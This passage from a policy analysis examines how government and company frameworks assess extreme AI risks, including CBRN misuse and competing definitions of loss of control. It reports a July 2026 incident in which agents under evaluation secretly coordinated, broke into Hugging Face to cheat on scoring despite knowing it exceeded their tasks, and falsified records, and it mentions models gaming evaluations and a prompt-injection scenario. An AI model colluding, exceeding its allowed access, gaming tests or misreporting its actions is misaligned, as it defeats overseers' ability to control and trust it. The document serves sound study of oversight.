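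Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' written frameworks, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI set the level at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the developers stated what probability of such harm it would accept, which is the "1 in 1,000" in the worked example, so an outsider can't do that calculation for any of them. They also scored almost nothing on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept.

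The company usually makes the final decision itself. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive decides together with an officer responsible for its framework. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a violation would be hard to prove where the framework only says what the company "may" do.

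Several frameworks also tie safeguards to what competitors do. Anthropic's May 2025 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, the company also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and Google DeepMind added a clause on risk relative to competitors when it revised its framework in 2025. Such clauses can give companies a reason to lower their standards when a competitor's are lower.

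In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note in a later version of their study that the company explained this change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without clear justification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors proceeded with weaker safeguards. That concern is reasonable for a single company, and it also supports having a public body set the same threshold for all of them.

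## Assessing risks that have no history of incidents

A public body that set a threshold for extreme risks would need a way to tell whether a model had crossed it. Assessors can estimate everyday risks largely from past cases. For example, a bank can count the loans its software wrongly refused last year and, if little has changed, expect a similar number next year. Assessors have no past cases to count for pandemics that began with a chatbot's advice because, as far as anyone knows, none has occurred.

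### How NIST's guidance relies on past evidence

NIST's AI RMF lists "explanations and documentation of risks based on empirical evidence of incidents" as one of four practices that make AI systems safer to operate. It also includes past uses and incident reports among the sources for estimating likelihood (Map 5.1).

Estimating risk from past incidents works for a product with predecessors. A hospital that buys software to read scans, for example, can look up how earlier software failed. The developer of a model that can do something no earlier model could has no similar context to consult. NIST's framework also allows "other data", but it doesn't explain what a developer should use when there are no past incidents.

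NIST foresaw part of the problem. It warns that some risks may be latent at first and grow as a system adapts, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in real use. It also wants organisations to have procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once somebody identifies it (Manage 2.3). Waiting until then is reasonable for a harm like a chatbot leaking customers' addresses, but not for one as severe as an epidemic.

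Eighteen months later, NIST was more explicit about the evidence it wanted. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) adapts the framework to generative AI (GAI), meaning models that produce text, images and other content. The Profile focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base at the time this profile was written". It leaves out, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". NIST may add risks in later versions, and expects to do so as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks".

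NIST's evidence test doesn't require a past incident. CBRN misuse is one of the Profile's 12 risks, although its entry opens with "In the future" and cites studies, not attacks. Loss of control and autonomous replication are not among the 12. NIST doesn't explain how much evidence would turn a speculative risk into an established one, so it's unclear how close these two came to inclusion. The focus of the public working group that informed the Profile may also have narrowed its scope. The group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosure of incidents, and most of the suggested actions concern those topics.

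If guidance leaves out speculative risks, it can add a risk only after there is evidence for it. That delay allows some harm even when the harm is reversible, and when it is irreversible, the first convincing evidence may be the disaster itself. There are still sensible reasons to leave these risks out. A company that prepared for everything that might go wrong with future AI would have little time for the errors and leaks that happen every week. NIST also describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as generally immature, so advice on dangers that nobody had measured could easily have been wrong.

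### Why an empty record proves little

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible rate of an event that has not happened yet. If the event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The derivation is short. If each trial has a probability *p* of producing the event, the probability of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

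(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is poor for small numbers of trials, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without an event | Example | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Years since the launch of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe | 53% a year |
| 9 | Successful launches of the space shuttle *Challenger* | 28% per launch |
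| 1,000 | Uneventful tests of a machine | 0.3% per test |
| 3,000 | Quiet years at a single firm | 0.1% a year |
| 3 million | More trials than anyone could run for most disasters | 1 in a million |

The 53% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and hardly anyone believes the yearly risk is that high. But people who think it is far lower must have reasons other than the four quiet years. The firm in the earlier worked example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, would get through four years without one 99.6% of the time. A firm a thousand times safer would do so almost 100% of the time, so four quiet years provide almost no evidence about which kind of firm this is.

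Engineers can still find a clean record reassuring. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that *Challenger*'s nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth launch, in 1986, which killed the crew.

Dividing the record into smaller trials doesn't help. Suppose people have had a billion conversations with chatbots and none has led to an epidemic. The limit falls to 3 in a billion per conversation, but at that rate the next billion conversations would lead to three epidemics on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

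The rule also works only if future trials resemble past ones. *Challenger*'s last launch took place in unusually cold weather, which stiffened a rubber seal. With AI, the trials change every few months as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have improved a great deal since. Uneventful releases of models that couldn't design a virus are therefore no evidence about the risk of releasing the first model that can.

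### Evidence that does not depend on incidents

Developers and governments have several substitutes for a record of past disasters. One is the capability test, which measures whether a model can carry out a step towards some harm, such as finding a flaw in software. In February and March 2026, the independent evaluator METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of that work, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

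Passing a capability test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have been poorly instructed or held back. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Some tests also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

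Studies of novices come closer to measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do, which is what matters for weapons. Researchers give two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. Early studies that NIST cites in the Profile found that models helped only minimally, but by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out meaningful help. The results no longer apply once a better model appears. Researchers also can't let participants make a real weapon, so they use written plans or harmless laboratory tasks.

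Small groups also limit what these trials can show. Suppose 30 novices try a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure with a model's help, and all fail. By the rule of three, their true success rate could still be almost 10%. At that rate, if 1,000 people with similar skills and bad intentions tried the dangerous procedure, nearly 100 might succeed. Ruling out lower but still alarming rates would take thousands of participants.

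Expert forecasts are available immediately and can draw on every kind of evidence. For the 2026 edition of their review, Bengio and colleagues used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to set out scenarios for AI's development. It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust, though. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. That probably goes too far, since forecasters can build a track record on nearer events, such as when a model will pass a given test. But people who predict test results well may not be good at predicting catastrophes, about which experts disagree widely.

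Near-misses offer harder evidence. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of them because they are much more frequent than disasters and often have the same causes. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But a count of near-misses depends on who was looking and who was willing to report, so a company that doubles its monitoring may find twice as many incidents even as it becomes safer. Converting the count to a rate requires the total number of agent runs, and even an accurate rate doesn't show what share of near-misses would have ended in catastrophe.

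Causal models break a disaster into steps. Chin built them for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin drew each path from hazard to harm as a flowchart and classified each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm. The flowcharts are useful even without numbers because they show where a safeguard could interrupt the path. Chin deliberately didn't estimate probabilities, so the models can't show whether a risk exceeds a threshold.

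Assigning a probability to each step of a path would introduce a new problem, because errors can compound. Suppose a path has five steps and an analyst gives each a 10% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened. The estimated probability of the disaster is then 1 in 100,000. If the true chance at each step is 30%, the probability is about 1 in 400. An error of a factor of three at each step has become a factor of 243 overall. The disaster could also happen through a path the analyst didn't identify.

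These methods work better in combination, since assessors can use a causal model to find the step that most needs a test and near-misses to check whether the test missed something. NIST's "other data" would include all of them. A company that follows the AI RMF may therefore use these methods, but it may also consult only an empty incident database.

### The debate over evidence-based policy

Politicians have used the lack of incidents as a reason not to legislate. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent severe harm from advanced models, and wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had argued in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties.

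Researchers have had a more careful debate about how much evidence is enough. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues, who quote this article along with Newsom and Lofgren, reply that such a standard systematically neglects some risks. Harms that are simple to measure and have happened before are easier to study. Companies also disclose selectively. When users found in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

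Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which stressed uncertainty to delay regulation. They also object that the article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Both points are reasons to read the article's argument carefully, but neither shows that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.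 They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

Critics of process rules worry that they will burden developers and that governments will use the information to justify stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They add that if the information persuades legislators to go further, legislators will be acting on evidence, as they should. The first answer is weaker for small companies, though rules that apply only to frontier developers would mostly exempt them.

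Casper and colleagues also note that voluntary documentation may fail because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, where an opponent could use them in court. A company that follows NIST's recommendation to document the risks it can't measure could therefore be creating evidence against itself. A legal duty on every developer to document these risks would remove the advantage of staying silent.

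By mid-2025, Bommasani and other supporters of evidence-based policy were asking for many of the same things. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They also recommended further work on if-then rules, which specify in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears, so that people can agree on a rule even if they disagree about when a danger will arise.

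The main remaining dispute is over when to impose substantive limits. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". In the 2025 edition of their review, they warned that early action might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society vulnerable. In the 2026 edition, they repeat the warning about waiting but say that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. This is a more serious objection to early action, because an entrenched rule can block a better one as well as waste effort.

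The 2026 edition also concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy and copyright to other reviews. NIST made almost the opposite choice in the Profile. The documents have different purposes, since NIST advises organisations on what to do and Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies. But the review shows that experts can assess uncertain risks in detail without claiming that the evidence is conclusive.

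An if-then rule helps with the dilemma only if its trigger comes before the harm. For example, a government could act when tests show that a model can help novices work with a pathogen. If it waits for the first outbreak, the rule will come too late to protect anyone from it.

### What the July 2026 incident changes

The break-in at Hugging Face gave governments direct evidence of one extreme risk at an early stage. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned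 tasks and joined it anyway.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records. OpenAI set the period in scope, which ended before a compromise of its own infrastructure, and could redact non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it.

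Under the test in NIST's Profile, the risk of agents evading their operators' limits now has an empirical evidence base, and the guidance NIST issued with two other agencies in October 2026 already covers "control incidents". The evidence does not cover every form of loss of control. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and METR's findings do not show that they could have resisted a determined shutdown.

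The incident also weakens statistical arguments that infer low risk from uneventful use. If 10,000 agent runs pass without trouble, the rule of three puts the rate of serious misbehaviour at no more than 0.03%, but only if the runs are independent. The agents in this incident influenced one another, and more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. When one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, 10,000 runs may be equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

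The episode provides mixed evidence about capability tests. METR's pilot had identified a related danger months earlier, without needing a major incident as evidence. But the break-in happened during a capability test, which shows that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. The test's design contributed. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the evaluation, as testers often must to see what a model can do. The incident therefore doesn't show how often the same agents would attack anyone in ordinary use.

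The July incident was a warning that came before a catastrophe. That is a fair argument for waiting for evidence about AI agents, which may well cause many small incidents before a large one. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker would try to keep failed attempts secret, and the first attempt that anyone else noticed could be the one that succeeded. The July incident provides almost no evidence about how likely such an attack is.

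Whether governments learn from the next warning depends partly on who is allowed to investigate it. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies, and that it weighed the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested that a law could make such inquiries compulsory above a set level of severity.

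## Weapons of mass destruction in the frameworks

US guidance addressed biological weapons without waiting for an incident, and they are the risk for which waiting makes least sense. CBRN misuse was the first extreme risk that federal frameworks took up, and they have continued to cover it after a change of president. NIST's centre for testing advanced AI has worked on weapons risks under three names. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

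### Why this risk came first

A person is responsible for the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, so an official can accept that a terrorist might ask an AI system for help while doubting that such a system could ever pursue aims of its own.

Governments also had agencies and rules for this danger long before chatbots, but they had nothing comparable for an AI system that copies itself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance usually known as AI 800-1, refers to homeland security planning scenarios and existing frameworks for dual-use research in the life sciences. It also refers to the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, on which NIST has its own programme.

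Finally, assessors can test for part of the risk. Laboratory work follows a sequence of steps with clear technical requirements, so assessors can use harmless substitutes to examine how much a model helps with each step. The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts this as an advantage, but warns that the scarcity of past attacks makes the baseline risk hard to estimate.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists 12 risks in alphabetical order, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The definition covers easier access to harmful information or design capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or to "other dangerous materials or agents". The draft called the category "CBRN Information", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in its comments. The longer name fits better because some AI systems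 do more than supply information.

NIST distinguishes text models from chemical and biological design tools. Text models could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack by helping them, particularly those without scientific training, find and combine knowledge that is often already public. Design tools are specialised systems trained on scientific data, and they may give users design abilities that text models can't, which could make the worst possible attack more severe. NIST recommends assessing whether design tools could help create new harmful agents as the tools improve, but none of the Profile's suggested actions mentions them.

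The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. A hand count, which could be off by one or two, gives these totals:

| Risk | Actions with this tag |
|---|---|
| Harmful bias or homogenization | 56 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | 31 |
| Data privacy | 29 |

CBRN misuse therefore gets about as many actions as privacy, a big change from the AI RMF, which never mentions weapons. But the total overstates how much attention it gets. All 31 actions are also tagged with another risk, and only eight mention CBRN or weapons in their text. The rest are general advice, such as publishing an acceptable use policy. By contrast, more than a dozen actions address only bias.

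Some of the eight actions are substantial. NIST suggests that developers write a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and cyber capabilities before they start developing a highly capable model (GV-1.3-003). It also suggests that they take reasonable measures to find CBRN information in training data and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004). More generally, it advises them to involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004).

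NIST also changed the AI RMF's instruction to stop when "catastrophic risks are present". The Profile's corresponding example of unacceptable risk is that "large-scale risks could occur" (GV-1.3-006), which is easier to meet because the risks need not be present yet. But the action is weaker, since organisations should reconsider their risk tolerance and "devise a plan to halt" a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007), rather than halt it.

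### The unfinished guidance on misuse

AI 800-1 is much more specific. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop large general-purpose models, and set out seven voluntary objectives. A developer that followed them would:

1. before training, forecast the model's capabilities from similar models already in use, and list who might misuse it and how;
2. plan safeguards for each dangerous capability;
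3. protect the model from theft;
4. test its capabilities and have a "red team" try to get past the safeguards;
5. decide whether the remaining risk allows release;
6. watch for misuse afterwards;
7. publish regular reports on all this.

The advice on testing addresses several ways a developer could underestimate a model's risk. Testers should try to get the best possible performance out of the model and allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do. The developer should also consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk it estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in real use, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain harms.

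Under the draft, if safeguards aren't enough, the developer should decide whether to modify or delay the release. Its guidance on theft is firmer. A developer whose safety case depends on keeping a model secret should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises. As in the AI RMF, the developer judges the result by its own risk tolerance.

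An appendix applies the objectives to chemical and biological misuse. It recommends that developers and government agencies divide the work, because developers understand their models and agencies have intelligence about potential attackers. Another appendix covers cyberattacks, but none covers radiological or nuclear weapons. The draft excludes smaller models built for one scientific field, although the institute acknowledges that people could misuse many of them too. It therefore neglects design tools, as the Profile does. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models and biological AI tools as separate problems and makes recommendations for each.

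NIST seems never to have published a final version of AI 800-1. The first draft came out in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, the month the new administration revoked the 2023 executive order behind it. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* set a comment deadline of 15 March 2025 for the second draft. Developers can still use the draft but have little reason to treat it as settled official advice.

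### The AI Action Plan and what followed

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has one heading on evaluating national security risks in frontier models and another on biosecurity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, the plan warns that frontier models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and calls on CAISI to evaluate such risks with the developers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that President Biden's national security memorandum on AI contained a similar provision.

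Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already given CAISI much the same job. In its charter for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) lists CAISI's tasks, which include unclassified evaluations of risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

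One public result is DualChem, a set of chemistry test questions that the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its purpose as helping government agencies determine the risk that models pose in chemistry. The same answer can support honest research or an attack. According to Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, the benchmark measures whether models help in such cases and where their safeguards fall short. CAISSI and other government experts advised on its scope and question categories.

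DualChem is useful, but it is a modest result for the time it took. Scale signed the research agreement in February 2025, five months before the Action Plan, and the first benchmark took another 20 months. DualChem covers chemistry but not biology, where the worst cases are larger. It also tests answers rather than laboratory work, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute had warned that a cheap test can indicate a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. CAISI may well have done more in private, since it has an obvious reason to keep results about weapons confidential, but outsiders can't tell how much.

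### The five questions applied

| Question | Generative AI Profile | AI 800-1, second draft | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name CBRN misuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it define the risk? | Broadly | In detail for chemical and biological misuse | No |
| Does it attach an action? | Yes, including tests and a plan to halt | Yes, with records to keep for each practice | Yes, for government evaluators |
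| Does it set a threshold? | No; organisations set their own | No; organisations set their own | No |
| Does it oblige developers to act? | No | No | No |

The Profile handles CBRN misuse better on these questions than the AI RMF handles "catastrophic risk", mainly because it gives a definition and specific tests, though it fails on the same two questions. It recommends minimum thresholds for approving a release (GV-1.3-002), but a company could follow this advice by setting a very lenient threshold.

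Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. The case for triggers is especially strong for weapons of mass destruction, because a government that discovers a dangerous capability without a planned response would have to negotiate with the developer while the model was already in use.

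### Does AI add much to what attackers already have?

Sceptics argue that AI models do little to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, and the studies that NIST cites, from 2023 and 2024, found little benefit over a search engine. An attacker would still need skill, materials and a place to work. Even the U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than controls on models.

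Another objection is that concentrating on the misuse of advanced capabilities can sideline harms from current systems, such as large-scale discrimination. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but they also include CBRN weapons in their list of intolerable risks.

The studies that NIST cites tested models that are now several generations old. In 2025, several developers added safeguards when they could no longer use their own tests to rule out that their models could help novices. This does not show that a novice with a chatbot could carry out an attack. The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is that an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

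Information can be public and still be hard to find, understand or apply, so the argument about public information is weaker than it looks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also describes barriers unrelated to secrecy. A model might make a complicated project seem manageable, or reduce the need for collaborators. Collaborators can lose their nerve or talk to the police, so a plot that needs fewer of them is probably harder to stop.

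How much risk a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. AI 800-1 applies only to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it, and it counts existing AI models among the tools they already have. If each of ten successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case. Measuring against a fixed base case, such as what people could do before chatbots, would show the accumulated increase.

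### Novices and trained scientists

Most of the debate concerns novices, but a model could help them little and still help a trained scientist a lot, for example by giving advice that only a specialist could understand or act on. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 novices and ten scientists would attempt an attack over some period.

| | No model | Model A helps novices | Model B helps scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
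| Each novice's chance of success | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Each scientist's chance of success | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Expected number of successful attacks | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The two models are almost equally dangerous, but a trial that recruited only novices, however large, would find no danger in Model B. The result depends on how many malicious scientists there are, which nobody knows. If there were one instead of the assumed ten, Model B would add very little risk. But a scientist's attack could be much worse than a novice's, and the table counts all attacks equally.

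The frameworks' wording only partly covers models that help experts alone. NIST's definition in the Profile includes easier access to "design capabilities" for anyone, but its explanation emphasises people without formal training. AI 800-1 covers models that can perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, "such as by" substantially lowering the barrier for "non-experts". Because that is only an example, a model that helps only experts could still qualify.

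The appendix to AI 800-1 comes closest to addressing experts who try to make new agents. The attackers it says a developer could consider include an individual with a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field, and its scenarios include the design of an enhanced or novel agent. But it also suggests that the analysis might focus on less sophisticated actors, and notes that a model matters less to people who could already succeed without it. That is true of a scientist working with a known agent but may not be true of one trying to make a new one, so a developer that dismissed all experts as already capable would miss the more serious case. The draft also excludes the specialised design tools that such a scientist might prefer.

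Safeguards against experts are also harder to design. Developers can train a model to refuse a novice's crude request, but a malicious chemist can ask the same questions as an honest one. AI 800-1 suggests restricting the riskiest capabilities to users who are less likely to misuse them. That would keep out most novices, but a malicious scientist may have the same degree and employer as legitimate users.

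## What frameworks mean by loss of control and autonomous replication

Governments largely agree on what CBRN misuse is, but have no shared definition of loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help detect loss of control, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, the term would apply to a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails.

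Other industries don't offer a ready-made definition either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the meaning of "loss of control" varies even within a single industry. In aviation, for example, it can refer to an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path or to a remote pilot who cannot command a drone.

### Four meanings

In AI policy, people use the phrase for at least four situations:

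- A system disobeys its operator, for example by editing files it had orders to leave alone.
- People cannot shut a system down.
- A system copies itself and gathers the money or computing power to keep running.
- A society gradually hands over its decisions to AI, perhaps without any system breaking a rule.

Unintended actions, resistance to shutdown, self-replication and societal dependence on AI can each happen without the others. An agent that edits the wrong files may still stop when told to, and an agent that resists being switched off may have followed every earlier instruction. A society could come to depend on AI systems that never disobey anyone or copy themselves.

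### The official wording

Five government texts and one government-backed scientific review show how much the wording differs:

- The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked, gave three examples of dangerous abilities that could make a large model a "dual-use foundation model". One was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".
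- Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in their 2026 review as scenarios in which general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".
- The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
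- California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, warns of a sudden leap in which AI starts "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power". According to China Daily, it says this could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control".
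- The "control incident" of NIST, NSA and CISA, from October 2026, requires "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight.

These texts define different kinds of things. The Biden administration described an ability, so a model that had never deceived anyone could qualify if tests showed it was good at evading oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA describe an event, which can happen whether or not anyone has tested the agent's abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe an outcome that they believed had not yet occurred.

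SB 53 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its list of critical safety incidents but doesn't define it, so developers have to decide for themselves what it means. The law does specify the harm required, which is death or bodily injury. One injured person is therefore enough, compared with more than 50 under the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Whose control, and can people get it back?

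Suppose a criminal steals a model and uses it to attack a bank. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, this would not be loss of control, because somebody would still control the model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which would include the stolen model. SB 53 refers to the "developer or user", and it isn't clear whether a thief counts as a user.

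The definitions also differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' review required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a loss of control would count if recovery were possible but very costly. The 2026 wording includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) welcomes the new definition as a basis for planning responses because it excludes lesser incidents, which need less urgent treatment.

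The European Commission's wording has no such condition. The word "reliably" also makes it broad, because humans arguably already cannot reliably direct a model that cheats on a test. A 2025 US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was broader still. It covered any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which could include a chatbot that swears against its instructions.

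A definition this broad would produce constant false alarms, which Stix and colleagues worry could make people dismiss the whole risk as speculative. But if the definition covered only irreversible disasters, officials would have no term for the warnings that precede them.

### What each text covers

The table compares the wording of the six texts with the four meanings. The row for China covers the passage quoted above and a separate principle on human decision-making.

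| Text | Disobeys its operator | Cannot be shut down | Copies itself and gathers resources | Society hands over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | If it uses deception or concealment | If it uses deception or concealment | Not in the definition | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not if people can easily regain control | Yes, if nobody controls it and recovery is at best extremely costly | As a capability that could contribute | Separate, as "passive" loss of control |
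| EU Code | Yes | Yes | As a possible source of the risk | Not clearly |
| SB 53 | Only above a set level of harm | Only above a set level of harm | Not by name | No |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Only in an extreme form | By implication | Yes | Partly |
| October 2026 guidance | Yes, if significant and uninstructed | Yes, if the agent's own actions prevent it | Yes, if uninstructed, but not by name | No |

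The entries for the executive order depend on its wording about deception. A model that openly refused to shut down would not fit the order's deception example, though other dangerous abilities could also qualify because the order's list was not exhaustive.

### An agent that follows a hidden instruction

Suppose a company's agent reads an email from a supplier. An outsider has hidden text in it that tells the agent to send them the company's bank details, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

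NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat an action directed by an adversary as the primary cause of a control incident, because they define "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. They apply the same reasoning to a model in which somebody has planted a backdoor.

The EU Code's definition could include the case, because the company failed to direct its agent reliably. But the sources of risk that the European Commission lists, such as deception and resistance to having goals changed, mostly concern the model's own behaviour, so the Code's drafters probably weren't thinking of a model that obeyed the wrong person. Bengio and colleagues' definition would exclude the case as long as the company could simply disconnect the agent.

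The exclusion in the October 2026 guidance is sensible, since the company's main problem is an attacker. But investigators need to know the cause of an event before they can classify it. For example, an unexplained bank transfer looks the same at first whether or not an outsider requested it.

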